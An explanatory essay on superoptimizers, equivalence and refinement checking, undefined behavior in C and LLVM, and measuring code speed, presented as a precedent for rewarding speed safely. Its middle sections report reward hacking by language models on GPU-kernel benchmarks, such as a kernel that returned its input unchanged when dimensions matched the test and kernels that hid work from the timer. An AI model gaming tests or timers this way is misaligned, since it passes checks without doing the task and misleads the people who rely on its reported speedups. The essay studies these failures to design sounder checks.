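# Superoptimization and verified program optimization as a precedent for safe speed rewards

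## Why rewarding speed puts correctness at risk

A superoptimizer searches for the fastest or shortest program that computes the same function as a given one. It takes a short piece of machine code, tries many alternatives, and keeps the best one that still appears to do the same job. Ordinary compilers also improve code, but they apply a stock of known improvements without guaranteeing that the result is the best possible. In *Stochastic Superoptimization*, Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012) called the original program the target and each candidate replacement a rewrite. The target sets both the speed to beat and the behavior the rewrite must reproduce.

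Massalin built the first superoptimizer in 1987. Compaq's research laboratory followed with Denali in 2002, and Bansal and Aiken with a generator of small x86 optimizations in 2006. Schkufza and colleagues introduced STOKE in 2013, and Souper, which works on the LLVM compiler's intermediate code, followed in 2017. DeepMind's AlphaDev applied reinforcement learning to the search in 2023. By 2025 researchers were training language models to write fast code for graphics processors, as in *Kevin* (2025).

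All of these systems rank programs by running time or a proxy such as instruction count. A score that rises as the rewrite runs faster is a speed reward, whether it guides a search or trains a model. The score does not measure correctness, so a separate check is needed for equivalence, meaning that the target and the rewrite give the same outputs on every permitted input. A false accept is a wrong rewrite that passes this check. Cox (2008) noted in *Superoptimizer* that false accepts were possible from the start. The sequences that passed the test in Massalin's program usually matched the function exactly, but this was not guaranteed, and a human had to inspect them.

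Reward hacking is the broader term for earning a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. *SpecBench* (2026) defines it so that instances can be counted. An optimizing agent sees a public metric while the experimenters withhold a private one, and a change counts as hacking when it improves the public metric but not the private one.

### An average that is wrong half the time

Suppose a program has to average two unsigned 8-bit numbers, rounding down. Such numbers run from 0 to 255, and a sum of 256 or more loses its top bit, so that 256 becomes 0. A safe way to write the average is

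`(a & b) + ((a ^ b) >> 1)`

which is one of several in Microsoft's *On finding the average of two unsigned integers without overflow* (2022), a post by the developer Raymond Chen. The operation `&` keeps the bits that are 1 in both numbers, `^` keeps the bits that are 1 in exactly one of them, and `>> 1` halves. A bit that both numbers share counts twice in their sum, so a + b equals 2(a & b) + (a ^ b), and halving that gives the formula. No intermediate value ever exceeds 255. For 200 and 100 the two parts are 64 and 86, and the answer is 150.

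This is the target, and it takes four operations. The obvious rewrite, `(a + b) >> 1`, takes two, but it is wrong whenever the sum reaches 256. For 200 and 100, the sum of 300 wraps round to 44, and the rewrite returns 22 instead of 150. The lost bit would have been worth 128 after halving, so the answer is exactly 128 too low in each of these cases. The rewrite is exact when the sum is 255 or below, which is true for 32,896 (256 + 255 + ... + 1) of the 65,536 possible input pairs, or slightly more than half.

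Whether the tests catch the fault depends on their inputs. Pairs drawn at random from the whole range expose it almost at once; the chance that 32 of them, STOKE's default number of tests, all pass is about one in four billion. But the fault never shows if both numbers in every test are below 128, and people tend to use small numbers when they write tests by hand. On such tests the rewrite always matches the target with half the operations, so it receives the higher speed reward.

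*Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reported this fault in the binary search Bloch had written for Java's standard library, where it had been present for about nine years. Binary search repeatedly averages two positions in a sorted list, and their sum overflows only when the list has roughly a billion elements or more. The same line had been in Jon Bentley's *Programming Pearls* for two decades, although Bentley had tested his program and proved it correct.

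With 8-bit numbers, a computer can run all 65,536 pairs, so no proof is needed. Two 32-bit numbers make about 18 billion billion pairs, which would take nearly 600 years at a billion a second. For these, most equivalence checkers use an SMT solver, an automatic prover for formulas about machine words, arrays and similar objects. SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories, which Barrett and Tinelli, in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, define as the problem of determining whether a logical formula can be satisfied with respect to some background theory, here the arithmetic of fixed-width words. The solver searches for values of a and b for which the target and rewrite differ. Any such pair is a counterexample, and a proof that none exists shows that the programs are equivalent. Erkok, in *Documentation.SBV.Examples.BitPrecise.BrokenSearch*, did much the same with Bloch's faulty line. The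 solver found that adding two positions of 2,147,483,647 causes an overflow, which gives an "average" of −1, and it proved the repaired line correct by comparison with a 64-bit calculation.

A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong rewrite, provided that its model of the machine and its own code are right. Even a sound method of proof can lead to a wrong conclusion if the machine is described incorrectly. For example, Bentley's claim that his line computes the average is true for ordinary integers, which have no largest value, but false for the 32-bit integers that the program used.

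On an x86 processor, the program in this example can be both fast and correct. The addition instruction saves the overflowing bit in a one-bit register called the carry, and rotating the sum through the carry halves it and puts that bit back. Chen's post gives this add-and-rotate version, which is correct for every input. A superoptimizer that searches x86 instructions could find it. But if the reward is the instruction count, this program and the faulty add-and-shift earn the same score, so only the correctness check distinguishes them.

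### Three causes of a wrong program with a high score

The faulty average can win in more than one way, and it is worth keeping the causes separate because they need different repairs.

**The specification omits something.** A written requirement might limit both inputs to 127 because the numbers come from a sensor with that range. The two-operation rewrite is equivalent to the target on every permitted input, so a perfect prover would certify it, but it would give wrong answers in use if someone later installed a sensor with a wider range. Antonio Rodríguez, commenting under the Microsoft post, defended the short formula, arguing that a programmer who knows the sum will stay in range can use it safely. He is right as long as the range is written down and stays true. Microsoft's *Answers to exercise from Scrollbars Part 11* describes a DOS game that averaged two memory addresses. This worked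 only while addresses were small numbers, a limit that was not written down, so the game became a compatibility problem for Windows 95.

A specification can also require less than its writer intended. KernelBench is a set of 250 tasks in which a language model must write a faster GPU kernel (a small program for a graphics processor) than the one supplied by PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found three tasks whose correct output is always zero. One of them normalizes some numbers so that their mean is zero and then takes the mean. On such a task, a kernel that returns zeros without computing anything is correct for every input, and it can achieve a speedup of 30 to 200 times. Neither more tests nor a proof of correctness would rule out this kernel, so Zhang and colleagues had to remove the tasks.

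**The check misses something.** Here the requirement covers the whole range from 0 to 255, but the tests contain only small numbers. KernelBench had a similar gap in its task for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. All the test inputs were positive. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the input unchanged whenever its dimensions matched those of the test (4,096 by 393,216). It passed with a measured speedup of 374 times, the highest in the benchmark, but failed when Zhang and colleagues reversed the sign of the inputs. Better tests partly fix this problem. After the stricter tests and a fairer timing comparison, 453 kernels still ran faster than PyTorch. Two language models audited them, and a manual review confirmed four hacks among the six kernels that both models had flagged. That count would exclude any hacks that either model missed.

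**The speed measurement is wrong.** The rewrite may return correct averages without being faster. If the timing program calls the function a million times with the same pair, a rewrite can store its last answer and repeat it, which looks very fast but doesn't help a user whose inputs change. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports a case from reinforcement learning in which the timer measured only the main queue of work on the graphics processor. Of 250 generated programs, 82 put their work on other queues, for an apparent overall speedup of 18 times. A measurement can also mislead because the baseline is too slow. When Zhang and colleagues changed a single PyTorch setting to allow faster matrix multiplication, GPT-5.5's unchanged kernels went from averaging 1.67 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88 times on the middle level of tasks. An equivalence proof would not catch either problem.

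KernelBench gives a rough idea of how much each cause matters in practice. Of its 250 tasks, the slow PyTorch comparison alone distorted 53, the weak tests alone distorted 29, and both together distorted 6, while 3 had a defective specification. The ranking is only suggestive, because a task counts as distorted if at least one of seven models was affected, and because the thresholds differ in kind (a loss of half the speedup for the timing problem, any failure for the tests).

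In some cases, it is also unclear whether the fault lies in the check or the specification. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another GPU benchmark, rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total, for exploits. The most common exploit, found in 259 kernels, was to compute in a lower precision than the task called for and convert the result back. If the specification requires the higher precision, the check missed a violation. If it requires only that outputs fall within a certain error, the kernels met it, and the complaint is about the specification.

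### Why deleting work is the cheapest speedup

Every instruction takes time, so removing one nearly always helps the score, whatever the instruction was for. Finding a better algorithm takes insight or a long search. Deletion takes neither. The averaging task shows how smoothly the slope runs down:

| Program | Operations | Input pairs answered correctly, of 65,536 |
|---|---|---|
| `(a & b) + ((a ^ b) >> 1)` | 4 | 65,536 |
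| `(a >> 1) + (b >> 1)` | 3 | 49,152 |
| `(a + b) >> 1` | 2 | 32,896 |
| `a & b` | 1 | 512 |
| `a` | 0 | 511 |

Each successive program earns a better speed score, and each passes some set of tests. The three-operation version fails only when both numbers are odd, and then by exactly 1, so a check that tolerates an error of 1 would never reject it. The last program returns its first input unchanged, as the ReLU kernel did, and passes if every test averages a number with itself.

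Taken to its extreme, a reward for speed favors a program that does nothing, because no program is faster. Most other rewards don't have this problem, since an empty program scores nothing at tasks like translation or chess. When speed is rewarded, keeping the program useful therefore depends entirely on the correctness check. Rewards for low memory use, low energy use or short code have the same defect.

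A reward for passing tests gives the same score to a program that mishandles an untested input as to one that handles it, so it favors neither. A speed reward usually favors the program that mishandles the input, because handling it takes extra instructions. Gaps in the check that would otherwise have stayed harmless then let the optimizer save time by leaving out that handling. Handling more inputs doesn't always take extra instructions, though. The x86 version of the average, for example, handles overflow without any.

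An optimizer can find such shortcuts without intent. Zhang and colleagues call the ReLU shortcut deliberate, and the kernel contained a correct routine for inputs of any other size, which suggests tailoring to the test. But a blind search through short programs would reach the same kind of shortcut because it is short. A clearer example from the same benchmark is a familiar numerical mistake that runs faster than the correct method. Several kernels needed the variance of a set of numbers, and the models repeatedly chose a formula that reads the data once, where the safer method reads it twice. On one task, the resulting kernel was accurate for test inputs between 0 and 1 but off by as much as 0.236 when the inputs were three times larger.

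Legitimate optimization also removes work, so a rule against removing work would be useless. On a task for GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, PyTorch launched seven separate kernels, each of which read its data from memory and wrote it back. GPT-5.5 merged them into one kernel that ran 8.5 times faster and gave matching results on all four kinds of test input. The merge removed memory traffic that had no effect on the output. The ReLU kernel skipped computing the output, and its speed reward was more than forty times as large.

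## Stating what the faster program must preserve

The averaging function returns a single number, so two versions of it are easy to compare. Most code also writes to memory, can stop with an error, and leaves values in registers. An optimizer must preserve the effects listed in its specification but may change any others.

On an x86 processor, the four-operation average and the add-and-rotate version return the same number, but they can leave different values in the carry flag and in the registers that held intermediate results. Whether they are equivalent depends on which of these values later code reads. Such values are called live, and a superoptimizer for machine code needs a list of live outputs before it can compare programs. If the list omits a register that matters, the search can accept a program that overwrites it, but if the list includes every register and flag, almost no rewrite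 qualifies.

Errors need to be specified with the same care. The LLVM compiler project's manual on undefined behavior describes a function that returns 3 / v when a condition c is true and 0 otherwise. Doing the division before checking c saves a branch, but when c is false and v is 0, the original returns 0 and the new version divides by zero. A specification may also leave out termination. *Exploiting Undefined Behavior in C/C++ Programs for Optimization* (Popescu and Lopes, 2025) notes that Clang, LLVM's C and C++ compiler, normally assumes that a loop without side effects will end. Clang can therefore delete such a loop without proving that it stops.

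Specifications rarely include running time, so a speed reward can directly harm security. A careful password check compares every character so that its running time doesn't reveal where the first mismatch is. A version that stops at the first mismatch gives the same answer sooner but leaks that position. Comparing outputs also doesn't detect the loss of security measures such as stack protection, which a language model has removed while optimizing code.

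### Three deletions that the C standard allows

C and C++ have hundreds of cases of undefined behavior, which are program actions for which the language standard sets no requirements. A compiler may assume that they never happen. *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2013) divides them into programming errors, such as using a null pointer, and operations that give different results on different processors. For example, shifting a 32-bit 1 left by 32 places gives 0 on ARM and 1 on x86. Requiring one result would take extra instructions on the other processor, so the standard leaves the result undefined.

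The same rule covers signed overflow. A programmer who worries that adding 100 to a signed integer might overflow may write

`if (x + 100 < x) return ERROR;`

This works on ordinary hardware. If x is 2,147,483,600, the 32-bit sum wraps round to −2,147,483,596, which is less than x, and the function reports an error. But signed overflow is undefined in C, so the compiler may assume that it doesn't occur. Without overflow, x + 100 is always greater than x, so the condition is always false, and the compiler deletes the test along with the error return. The program then continues with a negative sum. Wang and colleagues found that a 2001 version of gcc already made this deletion.

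They found a similar fault in plan9port, a set of Unix tools. A function printed a negative number k by printing a minus sign and then calling itself on −k. The most negative integer has no positive counterpart, so the programmers guarded the call with the test `-k >= 0`. Since k was negative at that point, gcc assumed the test was always true, and the function printed minus signs forever when given the most negative integer.

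A null check can disappear in much the same way. In 2009, the Linux driver for TUN, a virtual network device, contained these lines:

```
struct sock *sk = tun->sk;
if (!tun)
    return POLLERR;
```

The first line reads a field of the structure that `tun` points to. Reading through a null pointer is undefined, so the compiler may conclude that `tun` isn't null. That makes the null check that follows redundant, and gcc deleted it. As written, the mistake was mild, because reading address zero normally makes the kernel terminate the process. However, an attacker could map their own memory at address zero so that the read succeeded. The check would still have stopped the attack, but without it the kernel went on to write to an address the attacker controlled. The vulnerability record, CIRCL's *CVE-2009-1897*, lists Linux 2.6.30 and 2.6.30.1 as affected when built without the gcc option `-fno-delete-null-pointer-checks`.

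The third deletion involves no undefined behavior. OWASP's *Insecure Compiler Optimization* describes a program that reads a password into a buffer, uses it to log in, and then calls `memset` to overwrite the buffer with zeros. Because nothing reads the buffer afterwards, the compiler treats the overwrite as a dead store, a write that cannot affect the result, and removes it. The password stays in memory, where a later leak may expose it. Polyakov (2002), in *When scrubbing secrets in memory doesn't work*, tested a range of compilers and found that three removed the overwrite: gcc from version 3, Microsoft's, and SGI's MIPSpro.

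Both the program here and the compiler are correct by the standard, which gives programmers no way to require that a secret be erased. *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful* (Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues, 2017) surveys the workarounds developers have invented, but whether these work depends on the optimizer. The Linux kernel has a special function for clearing secrets, `memzero_explicit`, which worked with gcc. Borkmann (2018), in the kernel patch *lib*, strengthened it after a test showed that LLVM could still remove the clearing. LLVM's developers had treated a similar report as not a bug.

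### Refinement instead of equivalence

Equivalence is too strict for C, because on some inputs the target has no defined output to match. Compilers instead require refinement. As Wang and colleagues state the rule, a rewrite is legal if, on every input, either both programs give the same result without undefined behavior, or the target's behavior is undefined, in which case the rewrite may do anything.

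One line of code shows both its use and its danger. Popescu and Lopes give the example of replacing

`a + b > a` with `b > 0`

for signed integers. The rewrite saves an addition and is obviously right in ordinary arithmetic. Suppose the numbers have 8 bits and run from −128 to 127. The addition overflows for 16,384 of the 65,536 input pairs, exactly a quarter. If the hardware simply wraps the sum round, the two expressions disagree on every one of those pairs. With a = 127 and b = 1, the sum becomes −128, so the first expression is false while the second is true. An equivalence checker that models wraparound would reject the rewrite. A refinement checker accepts it, because the target is undefined on all the pairs where they differ. But programmers often write `a + b > a` precisely to detect overflow, and the rewrite removes the detection.

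Refinement works in only one direction. Replacing `b > 0` with `a + b > a` is illegal because it would make the result undefined for a quarter of the inputs, where `b > 0` gives a definite answer.

LLVM's intermediate code has more than one kind of undefined behavior. Division by zero and similar operations that stop most processors are immediate undefined behavior, which leaves the whole run unconstrained. If overflow were treated the same way, the compiler could never move an addition ahead of the check that decides whether the program needs it. When a signed addition from C overflows, LLVM therefore makes the result a special value called poison. Poison spreads through most calculations that use it, but it has no effect if the program ignores the result. Branching on poison is immediate undefined behavior. The instruction `freeze` stops the spread by turning poison into an arbitrary number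 that stays the same wherever the program uses it.

An older special value, undef, also stands for an arbitrary number, but each use of it may produce a different one. LLVM ranks these in order: immediate undefined behavior, poison, undef, frozen value, ordinary value. A rewrite may replace an item with a later one in this list, but never with an earlier one.

Undef makes some rewrites wrong even though they are correct for every ordinary number. Lobo, McIver and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Removing Undef Values from LLVM IR*, give the example of replacing 2 × y with y + y. The product is always even, even when y is undef, but the two uses of an undef y in the sum may be 1 and 0, which add up to 1. A superoptimizer that tested this rewrite only on ordinary numbers would never find the fault. LLVM's developers are removing undef for this reason, and between versions 10 and 21 they eliminated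 58% of its uses in LLVM's own code. The checker Alive2 still finds 136 wrong optimizations when run on LLVM's test suite, of which 25 are wrong only because undef exists.

Lobo and colleagues also report that LLVM keeps some optimizations that became unsound when poison was introduced. For example, LLVM simplifies a variable that is either x or undef to x, although x might be poison. The developers accept the risk of miscompiled programs because dropping these optimizations would reduce speed.

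Immediate undefined behavior can also let a compiler change what a program does before the undefined operation. If a program prints a message and is then certain to do something undefined, LLVM may delete the printing too. A programmer who adds print statements to find such a bug may see no output from them.

### Counting the code at risk

Wang and colleagues built STACK, a tool that finds code a compiler may discard in this way. They imagined a dialect of C in which overflow wraps around and a null pointer is address zero, which is roughly what many programmers expect. They call code unstable if an optimizer may change it under real C but not under this dialect.

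STACK approximates that definition with an SMT solver. For each piece of code e, it computes a condition R, under which the program reaches e, and a condition D, under which nothing the program executes is undefined. The solver then searches for an input that satisfies both. In the TUN driver, R for the line `return POLLERR` requires `tun` to be null, but D requires it to be non-null because the program has already dereferenced it. No input satisfies both, so a compiler may delete the line. STACK first tests R alone so that it reports only code that becomes unreachable when D is added. A similar query finds comparisons that D allows the compiler to simplify, such as `x + 100 < x`.

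STACK handles large programs by examining one function at a time, after copying in some of the functions it calls, so it can miss cases. It found seven of ten known examples. Between July 2012 and March 2013, the researchers ran it on systems including the Linux kernel, Postgres and Python, and developers confirmed and fixed 160 new bugs. The researchers also ran it on the Debian Wheezy archive, where 3,471 (40%) of the 8,575 packages containing C or C++ code had at least one report. About four-fifths of all reports involved null pointers.

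The Debian figure counts reports rather than confirmed bugs. Wang and colleagues checked every report for two programs, Kerberos and Postgres. All 11 reports in Kerberos, a login system, were real bugs, and an attacker could exploit one of them remotely. Postgres had 68 reports. Its developers promptly fixed 9, commercial compilers already discarded the code in another 29, and 4 concerned harmless redundant checks. No compiler in the study yet discarded the code in the remaining 26, which they call time bombs.

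A better optimizer can expose a latent bug of this kind without anyone changing the source. The 2001 version of gcc discarded one of six typical unstable checks, and the 2013 version discarded five. All 12 compilers in the study discarded at least one. A program that passes its tests under today's compiler may therefore fail when a stronger search optimizes it, even if that search is sound.

### Who broke the contract?

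Compiler writers answer that the program is at fault. The standard permits these deletions, so they think the programmer should fix the code. They add that the same reasoning removes a lot of unnecessary code. For example, a macro may test whether a pointer is null before reading through it. If a function uses the macro on a pointer it has already read through, the test is redundant and the programmer would want it removed. The same logic removed the check in the TUN driver, and the compiler cannot determine from the code which check was meant as a defense. STACK ignores code that comes from macros because it would otherwise raise too many false alarms.

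Critics think the contract is unusable. Wang and colleagues record that Tom Lane, a Postgres developer, complained in 2005 of gcc's "creative reinterpretation of basic C semantics". After the TUN case, Brad Spengler, the security researcher who wrote the exploit, argued that the kernel's failure to use the protective compiler option deserved its own vulnerability record. Sabin (2009), in *Linux 2.6.30+/SELinux/RHEL5 test kernel 0day, exploiting the unexploitable*, quoted him and asked why gcc didn't at least issue a warning when it found a null check to be useless.

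The critics have good evidence that experts can't keep to the contract. When Wang and colleagues showed the Postgres developers a faulty overflow check, the developers insisted on writing their own replacement, which also relied on signed overflow. In *It's Time to Get Serious About Exploiting Undefined Behavior*, the compiler researcher Regehr guesses that most or all runs of gcc and LLVM would be undefined under the 1989 C standard, though he knows of no tool that could confirm this.

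The objection is weaker for code that people don't write by hand. In *Taming Undefined Behavior in LLVM*, Regehr sees nothing inherently wrong with undefined behavior in parts of a system that developers never deal with directly. For instance, a compiler for a memory-safe language can guarantee that every memory access is within bounds, and undefined behavior in the intermediate code is an efficient way to pass that guarantee to the optimizer.

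### What the freedom buys in speed

The usual defense of undefined behavior is that it lets compilers produce faster code. A common example is a loop that uses a 32-bit counter to index an array on a 64-bit processor. Unless the compiler can assume that the counter never overflows, it has to widen the counter to 64 bits at each array access. With that assumption, it can use a 64-bit counter throughout, which makes the loop up to 40% faster on some processors.

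Whole programs gain much less from exploiting undefined behavior. Popescu and Lopes identified 18 ways in which LLVM exploits it and added or reused a compiler option to switch off each one. They compiled 24 programs, including a video encoder, a database and LLVM itself, and ran 129 performance tests on Intel, AMD and ARM servers. They treated differences of up to 2% as noise and concluded that the overall gains were minimal. On ARM with link-time optimization, which works across all of a program's files at once, programs ran faster on average when LLVM did not exploit undefined behavior.

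Some programs did slow down, and the researchers traced 12 of the larger changes to their causes:

| Outcome of switching off an exploitation | Cases | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that link-time optimization recovers | 2 | −13% each |
| Loss that moderate compiler changes could recover | 5 | −2.1% to −4.2% |
| Loss with no practical remedy | 2 | −3% and −4% |
| Loss caused by a bug in the program | 1 | −1% |
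| Gain | 2 | +3% and +7% |

Keeping null checks would have stopped the TUN attack, but it slowed a compression program by 3.2%, one of the recoverable losses. The 4% loss without a remedy occurred in simdjson, a library for reading data files. Its developers had explicitly told the compiler to assume that certain conditions hold, so the speed came from assumptions they chose to make rather than from those built into C.

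The study covers only one compiler, and Popescu and Lopes think they probably missed some of the ways it exploits undefined behavior. Other kinds of program may also depend more on undefined behavior. The study measures how much programs slow down when the compiler stops exploiting errors, but a write outside an array still corrupts memory in those programs. Detecting errors slows programs much more. Popescu and Lopes cite two studies in which turning on all of a compiler's hardening options made some programs almost three times slower.

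### Narrowing the freedom

The simplest repair is to write the check so that it can't overflow. The test `x > INT_MAX - 100`, where `INT_MAX` is the largest integer, catches the same values as `x + 100 < x`, and the compiler has to keep it, but the programmer has to know about the problem. The option `-fwrapv` instead makes signed addition, subtraction and multiplication wrap around throughout the program. It rules out the rewrite of `a + b > a` and preserves the overflow checks that people actually write. Wang and colleagues note that these options cover only part of undefined behavior, and that compilers may interpret them differently.

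C++26 introduces a middle category, "erroneous behavior", and applies it to reading a variable that the program never set. Lee (2020), in *Undef and Poison*, shows what compilers could do before with code like this:

`int x; if (cond) x = 3; f(x);`

If `cond` is false, x has no value and reading it is undefined behavior, so the compiler may drop the test and always pass 3. Under the new rule, reading x is still a mistake, which the compiler may report, but the read yields some fixed value chosen by the implementation. The compiler can no longer infer from the read that `cond` was true.

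The choice of target also determines how much freedom an optimizer has. Souper works on LLVM's intermediate code, where signed additions from C are still marked as never overflowing, so it may delete a check that relies on overflow. A superoptimizer that starts from x86 code must preserve any such check that survived compilation, because the processor's addition always wraps. At either level, the optimizer may remove the code that clears the password unless someone lists the password's buffer as live memory.

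## Choosing how to measure speed

Once a specification fixes what must stay the same, the optimizer needs a way to measure speed. STOKE's search can consider tens of thousands of candidates a second, but timing a few instructions reliably takes many repetitions, so optimizers rely on estimates. Roughly from fastest to slowest, they can count instructions, add up latencies, model the processor's pipeline, use a neural network's prediction, simulate the processor cycle by cycle, or time the program on real hardware. There are exceptions to this order, since some neural networks are faster than some pipeline models, and a simulated run takes far longer than a real one. Every estimate leaves something out, and a search will drift toward programs that look fast only because of what the estimate omits.

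### Counting instructions and adding up latencies

Instruction count treats a division like an addition, although a division takes many times longer. An optimizer that minimizes the count will therefore replace several fast instructions with one slow one. *Evaluating STOKE* (Kowalewski, 2022), a bachelor's thesis that repeated some of STOKE's experiments on a laptop, shows that count and time are only loosely related. STOKE reduced a function that counts the 1 bits in a number from 49 instructions to one, but the test program ran only about 12% faster than with gcc's optimized code. Part of the gap probably arises because Kowalewski also timed the loop that called the function. For a function with 18 `if` statements, STOKE found a rewrite with about half the operations. Kowalewski reports that it took 8 to 13% longer, but his table of times shows STOKE's version as faster, so this result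 is less certain.

By default STOKE uses latency, the number of clock cycles an instruction needs to deliver its result. Schkufza and colleagues assigned each instruction an average latency and estimated a program's running time, H, as the sum over its instructions. Their 2012 preprint gives the performance term as H(T) − H(R), where T is the target and R the rewrite. STOKE looks for the lowest cost, so this sign would favor slow programs. Against a target with H = 10, a rewrite with H = 6 would add 4 to the cost, and one with H = 14 would subtract 4. The correct form is

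`perf(R) = H(R) − H(T)`

or simply H(R), since H(T) is the same for every rewrite. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) gives STOKE's full cost as a weighted sum of perf(R), here the running time, and a term for how far the rewrite's outputs differ from the target's.

Adding latencies assumes that instructions run one after another. Modern processors start several at once if none of them needs another's result, which is called instruction-level parallelism. In the average `(a & b) + ((a ^ b) >> 1)`, the `&` and the `^` can run in the same cycle, so four one-cycle operations finish in three cycles. Another correct version,

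`(a >> 1) + (b >> 1) + (a & b & 1)`

has six operations but can also finish in three cycles, because both shifts and the first `&` can start together. The sum of latencies is 6 for this version and 4 for the other. Schkufza and colleagues found that their estimate correlated well with measured times, and that the outliers were programs with unusually much or little parallelism. A search guided by the sum will undervalue longer code that the processor can run in parallel. It may also overvalue lookup tables, because a memory read has the same assumed latency whether the data is in the processor's cache or in much slower main memory.

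As a remedy, STOKE takes the rewrites whose final cost is within 20% of the lowest, times them on the real machine and returns the fastest. This corrects the order among those rewrites, but a fast program is still lost if its estimated cost is too high for it to be timed. The six-operation average has a cost 50% higher than the four-operation one, so STOKE would drop it without timing it, even on a processor where it was faster.

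### Models of the processor's pipeline

More detailed models predict the throughput of a basic block, a run of instructions with no branches except possibly at the end. Throughput here means the average number of cycles per repetition when the processor executes the block over and over. Abel and Reineke (2021), in *uiCA*, proposed a deliberately simple model for Intel's Skylake processors as a baseline for judging the elaborate ones:

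`cycles = max(n/4, r/2, w)`

The block has n instructions, r memory reads and w memory writes. A Skylake processor can decode four instructions and perform two reads and one write per cycle. If each operation is one instruction, the formula gives 1 cycle for the four-operation average and 1.5 cycles for the six-operation one, but a single call to either takes three cycles. The right measure depends on whether the surrounding program waits for one answer or needs many independent ones.

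The best-known tool, llvm-mca, simulates a block using the timing tables in the LLVM compiler, but it leaves out the front end, the part of the processor that fetches and decodes instructions. Intel's own tool, IACA, is closed source, and Intel stopped supporting it in 2019. Abel and Reineke used small test programs to work out undocumented details of Intel's processors, then built uiCA, a simulator that includes the front end. *Ithemal* (2018) is a neural network trained on measured times. Its dataset for Intel's Haswell processors has 1.4 million distinct blocks, each timed over 100 repetitions. *Facile* (Abel, Sharma and Reineke, 2023) calculates a separate limit for each part of the pipeline and for chains of dependent instructions, and uses the slowest as its prediction.

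Researchers usually compare these tools on BHive, a collection of more than 300,000 blocks from real applications. Abel and Reineke found faults in its published timings. Nearly 20,000 of them were faster than a Skylake processor can physically run the block. BHive also timed each block by placing many copies in a row, whereas IACA and several other tools predict the speed of a loop. The difference can be large. In one example, two instructions took 3.44 cycles per repetition as a row of copies but only 1 cycle as a loop, despite the loop's extra jump, because the processor stores the decoded instructions of a loop. Abel and Reineke therefore retimed the blocks in both forms. The table gives average errors for Skylake, with Facile's figures from the later paper:

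| Predictor | Error on BHive's published timings | Error after retiming, rows of copies | Error after retiming, loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 17.2% | 17.3% | 10.0% |
| llvm-mca 10 | 27.9% | 15.6% | 12.0% |
| IACA 3.0 | 14.5% | 13.5% | 14.3% |
| Ithemal | 9.5% | 8.3% | 13.7% |
| uiCA | – | 0.45% | 0.38% |
| Facile | – | 0.69% | 1.08% |

On loops, the simple formula, with a small adjustment for the loop's own instructions, beat llvm-mca, IACA 3.0 and Ithemal. Newer versions aren't necessarily more accurate. When Abel and colleagues tested llvm-mca 15, its errors on Skylake were the same as version 10's.

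For an optimizer, the order of the candidates matters more than the exact number of cycles. The two papers measure order with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when a predictor puts every pair of blocks in the right order and 0 when it does no better than chance. On Skylake loops, uiCA scores 0.99 and llvm-mca 10 scores 0.80. Ignoring ties, uiCA therefore misorders about one pair in 190 and llvm-mca about one in ten. Competing rewrites of the same target are probably harder to order than these pairs, since their speeds are closer together.

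### An optimizer is an adversarial programmer

The 1% errors hold only under the tools' assumptions that every memory access hits the fastest cache and that the processor predicts every branch correctly. Abel and Reineke also removed blocks with division or square root instructions, and blocks whose timing might depend on whether two memory addresses coincide. They explicitly assume that the code comes from a compiler or from a "reasonably competent, non-adversarial programmer", an assumption that others in the field often leave unstated.

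A superoptimizer tries huge numbers of odd instruction sequences and keeps those with the best scores. For example, some x86 instructions carry a prefix that changes their length, and each one delays an Intel front end by three cycles. llvm-mca doesn't model the front end, so its scores leave out this delay and can't steer a search away from these instructions. Facile assumes that each part of the pipeline works at its best, so whenever it is wrong, it predicts too few cycles, and a search would tend to find the blocks it underestimates most.

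Learned predictors are also less accurate on code unlike their training data. DiffTune, which uses machine learning to set llvm-mca's parameters, was trained on blocks timed by running copies one after another, without a loop. Its average error on Skylake was 24% for blocks timed this way and 105% for blocks timed in loops.

Ritter and Hack (2022), in *AnICA*, tested how well the tools agree on unusual code. They generated 10,000 blocks of four random instructions and asked several predictors for the throughput on a Haswell processor. Every pair of predictors disagreed on a substantial number of blocks. Even versions 9 and 13 of llvm-mca gave answers more than 50% apart for 23% of the blocks. A guided search would produce less strange code than this, but that code would probably be closer to the random blocks than to BHive's compiled code, so the table likely understates the errors for a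 superoptimizer. Their tool, AnICA, reduces thousands of such disagreements to a few dozen descriptions of the instructions involved. An optimizer's developer could use these to decide which candidates to time instead of trusting the model.

Greater accuracy also slows the search. In Abel and Reineke's tests, uiCA took about 105 milliseconds per block, llvm-mca 36, IACA 10, and Ithemal 8 once it was running. At those rates, a search could score only about 10 candidates a second with uiCA and 125 with Ithemal. Facile is almost a hundred times faster than Ithemal, so a search could score several thousand a second with it. Of these models, only Facile comes close to both uiCA's accuracy and the speed of STOKE's search.

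### Timing on real hardware

Measurements on the real machine include everything the models ignore, but they also include noise. In *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023) timed 500 pairs of identical programs with the benchmarking tool Hyperfine. The speedup should have been 1, but they measured an average of 1.12 with a standard deviation of 0.36, and the top 5% of pairs showed a speedup of 1.91.

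Some of that average may be an artifact of averaging ratios. Suppose a program takes one second or two seconds equally often. Dividing one run's time by another's gives 1, 1, 2 or ½ with equal probability, and these average 1.125. An average of ratios can therefore show a speedup even when neither program is faster. The geometric mean of the same four ratios is 1.

Choosing the fastest of several candidates increases the effect of measurement error. If an optimizer times eight rewrites that are no faster than the target, and the errors are independent, there is a 34% chance that at least one measurement has an error in the most favorable 5%. With 100 rewrites, the chance is over 99%. The optimizer would then report a large speedup that is only measurement error. Timing the winner again and using only the new measurements removes this bias.

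Careful repetition can make the noise very small. To retime BHive's blocks, Abel and Reineke switched off all but one processor core, measured each block 100 times and discarded the highest and lowest fifth of the results. They dropped any block whose remaining values differed by more than 0.02 cycles.

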